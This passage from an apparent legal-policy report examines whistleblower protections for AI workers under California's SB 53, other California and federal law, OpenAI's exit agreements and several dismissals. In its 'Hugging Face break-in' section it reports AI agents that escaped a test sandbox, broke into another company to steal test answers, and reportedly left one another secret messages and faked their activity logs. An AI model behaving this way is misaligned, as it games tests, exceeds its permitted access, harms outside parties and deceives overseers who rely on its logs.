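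Large frontier developers must also provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can anonymously report dangers and violations of SB 53. The company must tell the reporter every month how its investigation stands and what it has done. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing in a report. The monthly updates help the worker decide whether to go to the state, since repeated updates without progress suggest that the company isn't acting on her report. But because directors may receive reports only once a quarter, a company could release a model before its board learns that a researcher objected.

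SB 53 does not define a "reasonable" reporting process. LawAI warns that workers may distrust a process run by the company's own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or by an executive who might be the subject of a report. It also points out that the act does not expressly stop a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. Identifying the reporter may be easy if only a few people knew about the test described in the report. A company could make this harder by opening the process to all its staff, but the act requires access only for covered employees.

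Every frontier developer, large or small, must notify its covered employees of their rights, either through workplace notices or in writing each year. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) describes this as a duty to notify all employees, but the act mentions only covered ones. An individual written notice may therefore be useful evidence that the company regarded the recipient as covered, and much stronger evidence than a poster that everyone can see.

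### When an honest report may not be protected

A covered employee can use the anonymous process if she believes *in good faith* that her information shows a danger or a violation. Section 1107.1 protects her from retaliation only if she has *reasonable cause* for that belief, which depends on her evidence as well as her honesty.

Suppose a researcher hears from two colleagues that a manager has deleted the results of a failed biological weapons test. She believes them and files an anonymous report without looking for the results, which she could have found in a minute. The manager had only moved the file. The company works out who wrote the report and demotes her. She used the process as the act allows, but a court might find that what her colleagues told her did not give her reasonable cause. LawAI concludes that a worker in this position has no claim under section 1107.1.

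The act, which courts must interpret liberally, requires a reasonable process, so she could argue that a process that exposes honest users to punishment doesn't qualify. But the ban on retaliation is in a different subdivision and uses the stricter standard, so she could easily lose.

The gap weakens the process for early, uncertain warnings, where it should be most useful. A company ought to want these warnings because it can check them in private and with little effort. But the safest course for the worker is to collect evidence before reporting, and by then the model may be on sale. Developers could close the gap themselves by promising not to punish anyone who uses the process in good faith.

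### Reporting to officials

Outside the company, the obvious recipient of a report is California's Attorney General, the only official who can sue for SB 53's penalties. Tech Policy Press finds it unclear whether "the Attorney General" in section 1107.1 means California's or the United States'. The full act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), suggests it means California's, because it requires the same official to report to the state legislature. The difference matters little, because the US Attorney General would count as a federal authority.

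If a report reveals a violation, the state can demand documents and sue. LawAI finds no clear mandate for the Attorney General to intervene when a report reveals only a danger. Rob Bonta's suit against OpenAI suggests a possible way to intervene, because a public nuisance claim does not require a violation of SB 53. No court has yet accepted that theory against an AI developer.

Covered employees may report either ground through the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline, whose staff refer calls to the appropriate agency. Section 1102.7 of the Labor Code, which governs the hotline, requires officials to keep the caller's identity confidential during their initial review, so LawAI slightly overstates when it says that the external channels carry no requirement of anonymity or confidentiality. The caller has less protection after that review. The Attorney General may pass a covered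 employee's report to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. He must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but the act does not mention the risk to the worker. It does exempt the report from public records requests.

The law does not define "federal authority." The term would clearly include the Federal Trade Commission, which could investigate a deceptive claim, and the FBI, which could investigate a break-in. LawAI wrote in early 2026 that no federal authority had established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks as such. Both LawAI and Tech Policy Press doubt whether a member of Congress counts. Section 1102.5 protects an employee who testifies about a violation at a legislative hearing, but section 1107.1 has no equivalent rule for testimony about a danger.

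California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) is the most confusing recipient. It receives the developers' incident reports, and Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where members of the public can also report critical safety incidents confidentially. A covered employee might take a warning there, but section 1107.1 does not list the office, so a report of danger sent to the portal is not expressly protected. Section 1102.5 does expressly protect a report of a violation sent there, because the office is a government agency.

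An engineer who reports an incident to the office after her company has missed the 15-day deadline is reporting a violation. If the company has already filed its own report, or still has a week left, there may be no violation for her to report. LawAI suggests that this gives developers a reason to tell their staff when they have notified the state.

The office must review incident reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public. It can pass reports on, but it has no clear power to make a developer change anything. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the office could use its powers to demand more detailed risk assessments. The act requires the office to set up a way for developers to submit summaries of these assessments, which is a weak basis for dictating what the summaries contain.

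| Recipient | Report of a violation | Report of a danger that breaks no law | What the recipient can do | Is the worker's identity protected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Any employee | Covered employees | Fix the problem, but need not reply | No |
| Anonymous internal process | Covered employees; others if the company lets them use it | Covered employees | Investigate, with monthly and quarterly updates | Yes, but the company may try to work it out |
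| California's Attorney General | Any employee | Covered employees | Investigate and sue over violations; less clear for dangers | On the hotline, during the initial review |
| Federal authority | Any employee | Covered employees | Depends on the agency | Depends on the agency |
| Office of Emergency Services | Any employee | Not expressly protected | Review the report and pass it on | The portal is confidential |
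| Press or public | Not expressly protected | Not expressly protected | Publicise the problem | Only by the journalist's promise |

Workers also need to believe that officials will understand them. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, asked employees of frontier laboratories how confident they were that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch report that every respondent was "not very confident" or "not confident at all". They do not give the number of respondents, and people who answer a whistleblower charity's survey may be more sceptical than their colleagues.

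Before SB 53 passed, the Institute for Law & AI recommended a dedicated state hotline or office for AI disclosures. It made the proposal in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), its comments to the governor's expert group. It argued that companies would benefit too, because specialists would handle their trade secrets securely. The legislature chose the general hotline instead.

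### Why the press is not on the list

Neither section lists journalists or the public as recipients, although Tech Policy Press describes SB 53 as protecting covered employees who "warn the public". LawAI confirms that the act does not expressly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is extreme and imminent.

The legislature did not explain this omission directly, but it warned in its findings that publishing workers' reports might endanger people or hamper the response to an incident. A report that a model's safeguards fail might well show readers how to defeat them. AI companies had also lobbied Senator Wiener's team about leaks of proprietary information.

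These reasons do not apply equally to every report. A worker who reveals that her company stopped a six-week trial after two weeks discloses nothing that would help a terrorist. Federal law sets a different rule for the government's own employees. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the US Supreme Court ruled for an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to cut protection on certain flights, because no statute specifically prohibited the disclosure.

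An AI worker who goes to the press has some legal arguments. California courts allow claims for dismissals that violate public policy, and according to Tech Policy Press, this doctrine gives AI employees significant rights. But it is much less certain to protect a leak to a newspaper than section 1102.5 is to protect a call to the Attorney General. If officials ignore a worker's report, her clearest legal option is to report to another official.

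### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, the known damage was far below $1 billion, and the agents were looking for the answers to a test, not for model weights. The break-in could therefore count as a critical safety incident only under the category for models that deceive their developer.

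Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined each part of that definition in the month of the attack:

- **Deceptive techniques against the developer:** The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers, but at that time nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide it.
- **Outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour:** Arguably met, since the test was designed to elicit hacking and not deception.
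- **Materially increased catastrophic risk:** The hardest part to satisfy, because the attack caused little financial harm and no injuries.

They concluded that OpenAI was arguably not required to report the incident. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes further and says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That overstates the exclusion, which covers only tests designed to elicit deception.

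On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Stronger evidence of deception appeared later that month when, according to Mission Local, the research group METR reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs.

The last part of the definition remains open. Arnold and Llerena stress how little damage the agents did, but the question is what their behaviour showed about future risk. Hundreds of agents evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack that no human had ordered, which matches two of the ways the act says a catastrophe could happen. The state would still have to link this behaviour to possible harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The case for a duty to report was stronger by September than Snow's answer suggests,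 though a court could easily rule either way.

An employee's right to report the break-in did not depend entirely on this classification. The following cases are hypothetical because no protected report about the break-in has become public.

Suppose an engineer on the testing team saw agents reach the internet in May. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had already detected irregular activity by then. The engineer would very probably be a covered employee, and she could report a danger to her manager, through the anonymous process, to the Attorney General or to the FBI. To report on this ground, she would not need a critical safety incident or any harm to have occurred, but she would need reasonable cause to believe that agents like these could cause a catastrophe. Her best evidence would be that the agents had found an unknown flaw, escaped and acted without supervision. OpenAI would answer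 that a few stray agents in a test are far from causing $1 billion in damage, so her claim would be credible but could fail.

A communications officer would not normally be covered, so she could not rely on the danger ground. But if the company had publicly promised secure testing and constant monitoring, and she had read internal messages that showed otherwise, she could report a false statement to her manager, the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services. Her report would be easier to defend than the engineer's, although she knew far less about the agents.

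A third employee might have wanted to report that OpenAI failed to notify the state. The company announced its role on 21 July, so if the incident was reportable, the deadline passed by 5 August at the latest. Her belief that OpenAI had committed a violation would have been harder to defend after Snow's testimony on 10 August, and easier again once METR had described the faked logs. Under the reasonable cause standard, the same report can therefore be better or worse protected depending on the week she sends it.

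She might also have considered computer crime law. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing, it would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But the act punishes intentional unauthorised access, and OpenAI had not told its agents to attack Hugging Face. An employee who did not yet know who had given the instructions might still have had reasonable cause to report a crime.

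Insiders could have added the most information about the period before the attack. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited METR and its partner, Redwood Research, to examining events from 26 June to 13 July, and that the researchers agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. An employee who was there in May could tell the Attorney General what managers knew, and her whistleblower protection would not depend on the terms OpenAI set for the researchers.

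### The yearly summaries

From 1 January 2027, two California offices must each send the legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated summary every year. The Office of Emergency Services will summarise the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General will summarise the reports from covered employees that he has reviewed. The act requires officials to "produce" and "transmit" the summaries but does not expressly require publication, though reports to the legislature are normally public.

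The Attorney General's summary covers only reports that covered employees make under SB 53's own whistleblower provisions, so it need not include a sales manager's report under section 1102.5. It will also leave out reports that workers make only to their companies or to federal agencies. The Attorney General must also omit anything that would compromise a covered employee's confidentiality. There are so few frontier developers that even a count by company or subject might identify someone.

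The incident summary may also contain little information. If the Office of Emergency Services keeps to its view of the Hugging Face break-in, the summary will omit the best-known AI incident of 2026. Aggregated totals will not show whether a low number means that developers had few incidents, that the definition excluded them or that companies failed to report them. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

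### Do the thresholds deter reports?

LawAI and Tech Policy Press both expect the thresholds to discourage workers from speaking up. AI risks are new and uncertain, so a researcher may have good evidence that a safeguard fails without knowing whether the failure would kill ten people or ten thousand. She may stay silent if she guesses too low, or lose her protection and her job if a court later finds her fears exaggerated. Tech Policy Press adds that companies will use each qualification in the definition to contest claims.

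Arnold and Llerena make a similar criticism of incident reporting. The law requires a report only if an incident shows increased risk, but officials often cannot tell whether it does until they have the facts. Covered employees face the same problem, but for them a mistake can end their careers.

Defenders of the thresholds want to keep the law focused. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The California Legislature's floor analysis called the bill a "very light-touch approach". Officials with little AI expertise could miss an urgent warning among hundreds of trivial ones. The trade associations' point about disagreement among researchers also supports keeping the thresholds.

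The argument for focus applies much better to companies' duties than to workers' protection. A low threshold for incident reports would make every developer file more paperwork, but workers could still choose whether to report if the threshold for protected disclosures were low. The Attorney General could set aside a weak report after reading it. The requirement of reasonable cause already excludes rumours, and the words "specific and substantial" exclude vague fears. The casualty threshold mainly adds the risk that a worker with solid evidence of a serious but smaller danger will have no protection.

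Nobody has measured how many workers the thresholds deter, and counting the reports that officials receive will not show how many people decided against making one. The effect is probably greater at smaller frontier developers than at large ones, because smaller developers publish less and so give employees fewer violations to report.

Proposals to change the law have focused on incidents. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to cover conduct by models in training or testing that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the governor asked officials in September how to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The officials'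 November recommendations include wider incident reporting, a 48-hour deadline instead of 15 days, and whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

These changes need legislation. On 26 November, Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026) reported that Newsom was still seeking legislative leaders' agreement before calling a special session. Wider incident reporting requirements would help workers indirectly, because a company that concealed a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would then be breaking the law, and any employee could report the violation. Lowering the casualty threshold for reports of danger is not on CalMatters' list.

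## Silencing agreements, retaliation and legal remedies

A worker whose report would meet every condition in California's Labor Code may still keep quiet because she has signed a contract that seems to forbid reporting or because she expects to lose her job. California and federal law override some of these contracts and let her sue if her employer punishes her for reporting.

### How a contract keeps people quiet

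Most AI workers sign a confidentiality agreement when they join a company, which bars them from revealing internal information. Developers have good reasons to want one, since a leaked security flaw or set of model weights could do real harm. A non-disparagement agreement bars criticism, even if it is based entirely on public facts. Companies usually ask for one when someone leaves, often in exchange for money.

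Other clauses interfere with reports to officials more directly. An agreement may require the worker to get the company's consent before giving information to a government agency, or to give up any reward an agency might pay her. It may also forbid her to reveal that the agreement exists.

Non-disparagement clauses can deter criticism even if no court would enforce them. Suppose a departing researcher owns $2 million of company equity and would forfeit it by criticising her employer. Her lawyer thinks there is a 90% chance that a court would strike the clause down. The remaining 10% is still an expected loss of $200,000, before legal fees, and she gains nothing personally by speaking. If the agreement is also secret, she can't ask former colleagues whether the company has ever carried out the threat.

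### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging the agreement would breach it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned), according to a Vox article by Kelsey Piper quoted in Willison (2024). That equity was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

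Vox later reported that OpenAI gave some people seven days to sign, although an earlier document had allowed 60. The company also had leverage because its shares did not trade on a stock market. Employees could usually sell them only in sales that the company organised, and it could decide who took part.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million, which he estimated was about 85% of his family's net worth. He remained free to criticise OpenAI, but his original confidentiality agreement still barred him from revealing its secrets. He later signed the "Right to Warn" letter, in which AI workers asked for more freedom to raise concerns.

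Vox published its first article on 17 May 2024. Altman apologised the next day in a post that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision but should have.

Leaked documents soon cast doubt on the second claim. Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers that put former employees' equity at risk. Altman signed corporate documents that let OpenAI take equity back, which shows that he approved the power, but not that he had read the clause or knew how managers were using it. In a sworn statement described in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov accused Altman of lying directly to employees about how much he knew.

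OpenAI changed course on 23 May, telling former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, according to CNBC's report on NBC Los Angeles. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from existing clauses, except mutual ones, which also stop the company from criticising the employee. Senior people are the most likely to have negotiated mutual clauses, so the exception may have kept some of the best-informed former employees quiet. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the release covered "a majority" of past employees.

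OpenAI may well be right that it never took anyone's equity, since a company has no need to carry out its threat if nearly everyone signs. No court or regulator forced OpenAI to back down. It did so within a week of the first article, after one person had put most of his wealth at risk.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In June 2024, anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC. Their lawyers sent a letter on 1 July asking for swift enforcement (ABC News, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*). Both the complaint and the letter were about the company's agreements with its staff, not the safety of its models. The whistleblowers' law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, argued in *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) that the agreements stopped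 employees from taking concerns about AI safety to federal regulators.

According to Whistleblower Network News, the whistleblowers objected that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses did not exempt reports to the SEC. They also alleged that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and had to give up any reward for reporting. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork.

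Senator Chuck Grassley (2024), an Iowa Republican, wrote to Altman on 1 August asking for copies of any revised agreements, details of SEC investigations since 2023, and the number of employees who had asked OpenAI for permission to speak to federal authorities. The last question was a good one because even one refusal would have shown that OpenAI was enforcing the consent clause.

Stephen Kohn, one of the whistleblowers' lawyers, said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but The Washington Post could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). No penalty or settlement over the agreements is publicly known. The SEC often closes cases without announcing it, so the lack of a known penalty or settlement neither confirms the allegations nor clears OpenAI. The changes of May 2024 came before the complaint,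 so it did not cause them.

### Which agreements the law overrides

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making or enforcing any rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. A clause requiring a safety researcher to ask the legal department before calling California's Attorney General is therefore unlawful. Other employees rely on section 1102.5, which forbids rules and policies that stop them from reporting a violation of law.

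The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from contacting the agency about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It applies to both private and listed companies. In 2023, Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 because its separation agreements made employees give up whistleblower rewards. The investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million the same year. To receive their deferred pay, some of its departing employees had to declare that they had filed no complaints with the government. The OpenAI case is similar, because both companies required people to sign or lose money they had already earned.

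Rule 21F-17 covers only reports about securities law. If an OpenAI researcher believed that a model could help someone make a nerve agent, her report would have needed some connection to investors, such as a false statement to them about the model's safety. She could not have sued under the rule herself, since only the SEC enforces it.

The federal trade-secret immunity covers a broader range of subjects, because it applies to confidential reports of any suspected violation of law. It protects disclosures to lawyers as well as officials, since workers usually need advice before deciding to report. Companies must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements with employees and contractors. A company that leaves it out of a worker's agreement cannot recover extra damages or legal fees if it later sues that worker over a trade secret.

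The whistleblower immunity in federal trade secret law does not clearly cover a report of danger that involves no suspected violation of law. SB 53 protects a covered employee who makes such a report to the Attorney General, but a company might still sue her under federal trade secret law if the report contained technical details. She could argue that the lawsuit was retaliation. No court has decided the point, so she would be safer describing the danger first and providing technical details only if officials demand them.

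| Law | Whom it helps | Reports it protects from a contract | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, section 1107.1 | Covered employees | Violations of SB 53 and catastrophic dangers, to the listed recipients | Press and public |
| Labor Code, section 1102.5 | All employees in California | Violations of law, to officials or responsible people at the company | Dangers that break no law |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone | Possible securities violations, to the SEC | Safety problems with no link to investors |
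| Federal trade-secret immunity | Anyone, including contractors | Suspected violations, in confidence to an official or a lawyer | Dangers that break no law; protects only against trade-secret liability |

None of these laws would have given Kokotajlo the freedom he wanted to criticise OpenAI in public. The 2024 agreement would probably violate SB 53 if a developer used it with a covered employee today, because a lifelong ban on criticism with no exceptions could stop her from reporting to the Attorney General. The developer could fix most of that problem by adding a sentence that exempts reports to officials, while keeping the ban on speaking to journalists.

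Two other California rules might limit such an agreement. One requires non-disparagement clauses in separation agreements to state that the worker may still discuss conduct she reasonably believes is unlawful. It also gives her at least five business days to consult a lawyer. The other bars employers from requiring a release of claims before they pay earned wages. A court would have to decide whether equity like OpenAI's counts as wages.

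### What the companies publish about raising concerns

SB 53 does not require large frontier developers to publish the rules of their anonymous reporting process, and they vary a good deal in what they make public.

OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements. The policy sets out internal reporting channels, including an anonymous hotline. It also prohibits retaliation and recognises that employees may report to government agencies.

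Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy governs how the company handles dangerous capabilities. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously and promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed. Anthropic had used such clauses in some severance agreements, and one of its founders said in July 2024 that the company would not enforce them against people with safety concerns. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so a departing employee would need to check the current text before relying on that promise.

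Google's public code of conduct covers Google DeepMind's staff. It invites employees to report misconduct, offers a helpline and bans retaliation. Meta's public code has similar provisions. Federal law requires listed companies to have a confidential, anonymous channel for complaints about accounting, and both companies' arrangements reflect that general corporate purpose. Neither code has instructions for an employee who thinks a model has become catastrophically dangerous.

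xAI's published commitment is the shortest. Its August 2025 risk management framework states that employees have whistleblower protections that let them raise "imminent threats to public safety" with government agencies. SB 53 does not require a danger to be imminent, so an employee who read only the framework might underestimate her rights.

If a company's published policy invites staff to use a reporting channel and the company then punishes someone for using it, that worker can show a court that the company ignored its own rules. But a policy does not show whether managers follow it. The policies omit the figures that would help readers judge this: how many people used the channel, how many of them left within a year, and what changed after their reports.

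### A California retaliation claim, step by step

In the earlier example, an engineer's company claimed to have completed a six-week biological weapons trial that it had stopped after two weeks. She reports the false claim to the Attorney General on 1 March. In April, her manager removes her from the team testing the next model and cuts her bonus. In July, the company includes her in a round of layoffs.

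She must first show that her report was protected. She had seen the trial stop, so she had reasonable cause to believe that the company had violated SB 53 by making a false statement. The company can't defeat her claim by showing that officials already knew about the trial, because the California Supreme Court held in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023) that a report can be protected even if the recipient already has the information. Section 1102.5 would also have protected her if she had refused to sign a report she knew was unlawful, or if the company had punished her because it wrongly believed she had contacted the state.

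Next, she must show that the company punished her. The layoff clearly counts. The lost bonus and the removal from the team very probably do too, because they affect her pay and career. A cold remark in a meeting would not be enough by itself.

Third, she must show that her report was more likely than not a *contributing factor* in the punishment, meaning that it played some part in the decision, even if it was not the main reason. Since 2024, section 98.6 of the Labor Code has created a presumption of retaliation if an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of certain protected acts, including a report of a violation. The April changes fall within that period, but the July layoff does not. The presumption apparently does not cover a report of a danger that involves no violation of law, because SB 53 put that protection in a separate chapter of the code.

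She also has to show that whoever decided to punish her knew or suspected that she had made the report. If she reported anonymously, the better the system protected her identity, the harder it is to prove that her manager acted because of the report. She may need messages in which managers speculated about who made the report.

If an employee proves that her report was connected to the company's action against her, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons even if she had reported nothing. LawAI notes that this shift in the burden of proof applies both to covered employees who report dangers and to any employee who reports a violation of SB 53.

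The standard of proof can decide the case. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have laid the engineer off anyway. That is enough for the company to win on this point under the usual civil standard, but not under the clear and convincing evidence standard, which requires a high probability. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court confirmed that a worker does not have to prove that the employer's stated reason was a pretext. The worker in that case, a paint salesman, had reported a scheme to mistint slow-selling paint, and his employer said it dismissed him for poor sales.

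A company will prepare for this test before it dismisses anyone. Greenberg Traurig, which advises employers, recommends carefully reviewing every adverse action against a covered employee. Such a review may stop a vindictive manager from retaliating, or it may help him document a justification for doing so. The engineer's earlier appraisals and the list of others laid off would then be important, particularly if the company kept weaker performers on the same team.

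#### What she can win

A trial may be years away, so the engineer can ask a court for a temporary order, such as one reinstating her. For covered employees, SB 53 requires the court to grant suitable relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, and to consider whether the punishment would deter colleagues from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal, but it does not stop the company from disciplining her for something unrelated.

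If a fired whistleblower wins at trial, she can recover lost pay and other damages, and the court can order the company to pay her legal fees. At an AI company, the lost pay may be large. If she earned $400,000 a year in salary and $1.2 million a year in equity, six months without work would cost her $800,000. But she must look for another job, and what she earns there reduces her damages. An engineer whom a rival hires within two weeks may therefore recover relatively little, even if her claim is strong.

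An employee generally has three years to sue, or one year to complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, who can investigate without the employee hiring a lawyer. The employment contract may require private arbitration, which SB 53 does not prevent. An arbitrator can award the same remedies as a court, but the public may never learn what happened.

### A $10,000 penalty

Section 1102.5 adds a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. SB 53 did not raise that amount, and the violations for which the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million do not include retaliation.

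For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, just below the amount that makes it a large frontier developer, the two maximums compare as follows:

| Violation | Maximum penalty | Share of $500 million in revenue | Time the company takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation for reporting a violation | $10,000 | 0.002% | About 10 minutes |
| False statement, broken framework or unreported incident | $1 million | 0.2% | About 17.5 hours |

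The $10,000 penalty for retaliating against someone who reveals a false statement is one hundredth of the penalty for making the statement. LawAI considers this amount too little to deter a large developer, but says a worker's own lawsuit might. The penalty may not apply at all to retaliation over a danger report, because the penalty clause refers to violations of section 1102.5, while SB 53 protects such reports in section 1107.1.

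Retaliation could indirectly expose a developer to the larger penalty. Suppose a large frontier developer announces that anyone on its safety team can raise concerns without fear, and presents this as one of the ways it manages catastrophic risk. If its executives are demoting people who do so, the announcement may be a materially false statement. The Attorney General could then seek up to $1 million for that statement, in addition to anything the workers recover. No case has tested this argument, and it depends on the company having made a fairly specific promise.

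### What Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank add

Two federal laws, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, protect workers who report that a company has deceived investors. Neither covers AI safety as such, but both can apply when a company lies to investors about a safety problem.

Sarbanes-Oxley applies mainly to companies whose securities are registered with the SEC, along with their subsidiaries and contractors. It protects an employee who tells her manager, a federal agency or Congress about what she reasonably believes is securities fraud, a breach of SEC rules, or mail, wire or bank fraud. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that she need not prove that her employer intended to retaliate. As in California, she must show that her report contributed to the employer's decision to punish her, and the employer must then prove by clear and convincing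 evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

Dodd-Frank also covers private employers, but it protects only workers who have reported to the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against an executive who had reported only inside his company. A worker who follows the usual advice and tells her manager first can therefore lose Dodd-Frank's protection if the company fires her before she reports to the SEC. The act also offers rewards to some whistleblowers.

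| | California Labor Code | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which employers? | Private and listed | Mainly listed companies, their subsidiaries and contractors | Private and listed |
| Report about what? | A violation of law or, for covered employees, a catastrophic danger | Fraud or a breach of SEC rules | A possible breach of securities law |
| Is an internal report enough? | Yes | Yes | No, the SEC must receive a report |
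| First step | Lawsuit or complaint to the Labor Commissioner | Complaint to the US Department of Labor within 180 days | Lawsuit in federal court |
| Lost pay | Actual loss | Actual loss, with interest | Double, with interest |
| Can a contract require arbitration? | Usually | No | Yes, according to federal appeals courts |

A stock-market listing therefore changes a worker's legal protection. Suppose a private frontier developer lists its shares on 1 June. In April, a safety engineer tells her manager that a document for investors falsely describes the company's containment tests. If the company fires her in May, Sarbanes-Oxley will usually not protect her, and neither will Dodd-Frank unless she has also written to the SEC. If she instead gives the warning in June and is fired in July, she can bring a claim under Sarbanes-Oxley and keep the case out of private arbitration.

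Employees of Google and Meta already have this protection because Alphabet and Meta are listed companies. The act can also cover a private developer if it sells bonds that it must register with the SEC.

A listed company also makes far more statements to investors, in its registration documents, annual reports and calls with analysts, and employees can compare these with what they see at work. But neither federal law helps a researcher who warns that an accurately described model is dangerous, even if the company is listed.

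Another part of Sarbanes-Oxley applies whether or not a company is publicly listed, and makes it a crime to harm someone's livelihood in retaliation for truthful information they gave a law enforcement officer about a federal offence. The whistleblowers' lawyers cited it in the OpenAI case. Only prosecutors can bring cases under it, and they rarely do.

### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

In early January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy. She had opposed "adult mode", a plan to let ChatGPT hold sexual conversations, which Altman had announced in October 2025. According to Sayidali and colleagues, she had also raised concerns about child safety and was dismissed within weeks of her objections.

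OpenAI told Beiermeister it was dismissing her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, according to The Currency, citing The Wall Street Journal. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said she had made valuable contributions and, according to TechSpot, that her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She had been on leave before the dismissal.

The public facts fit both accounts. A company might use a colleague's complaint as a pretext to remove a critic. But it would also have to act on a credible discrimination complaint, even if the person accused had recently criticised a product. California law also protects employees who complain about discrimination, and an executive who objects to a launch is still bound by other rules.

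OpenAI's account is more credible if the male colleague complained before Beiermeister objected to adult mode, and hers is more credible if managers began looking for complaints after she objected. Timing alone cannot settle which account is right, because the answer also depends on who made the decision, whether they knew about her objections, and how OpenAI had treated other executives accused of similar conduct. Nearly all of that evidence is in the company's files, and some of it concerns a colleague who has his own claim to privacy.

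She would face an earlier difficulty under SB 53, since adult mode has no obvious connection to a catastrophe on the scale the act requires. To make a protected report, she would probably have needed reasonable cause to believe that the launch would break some other law, such as one protecting children. Objecting that the product was unwise or harmful would not have been enough.

If she could clear that hurdle, the burden of proof would help her considerably. She would have to prove only that her report contributed to the decision to dismiss her, not that the discrimination complaint was invented. OpenAI would then have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her over the complaint alone. She could therefore win even if the complaint was part of the reason for her dismissal. No court is known to have ruled on the dispute.

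### The three researchers fired in autumn 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The company accused them of sharing information with an outside AI safety organisation. In a statement reproduced in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, a spokesperson said the company's investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

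The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. In an open letter covered in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Balesni said the company told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, a reason he called a pretext.

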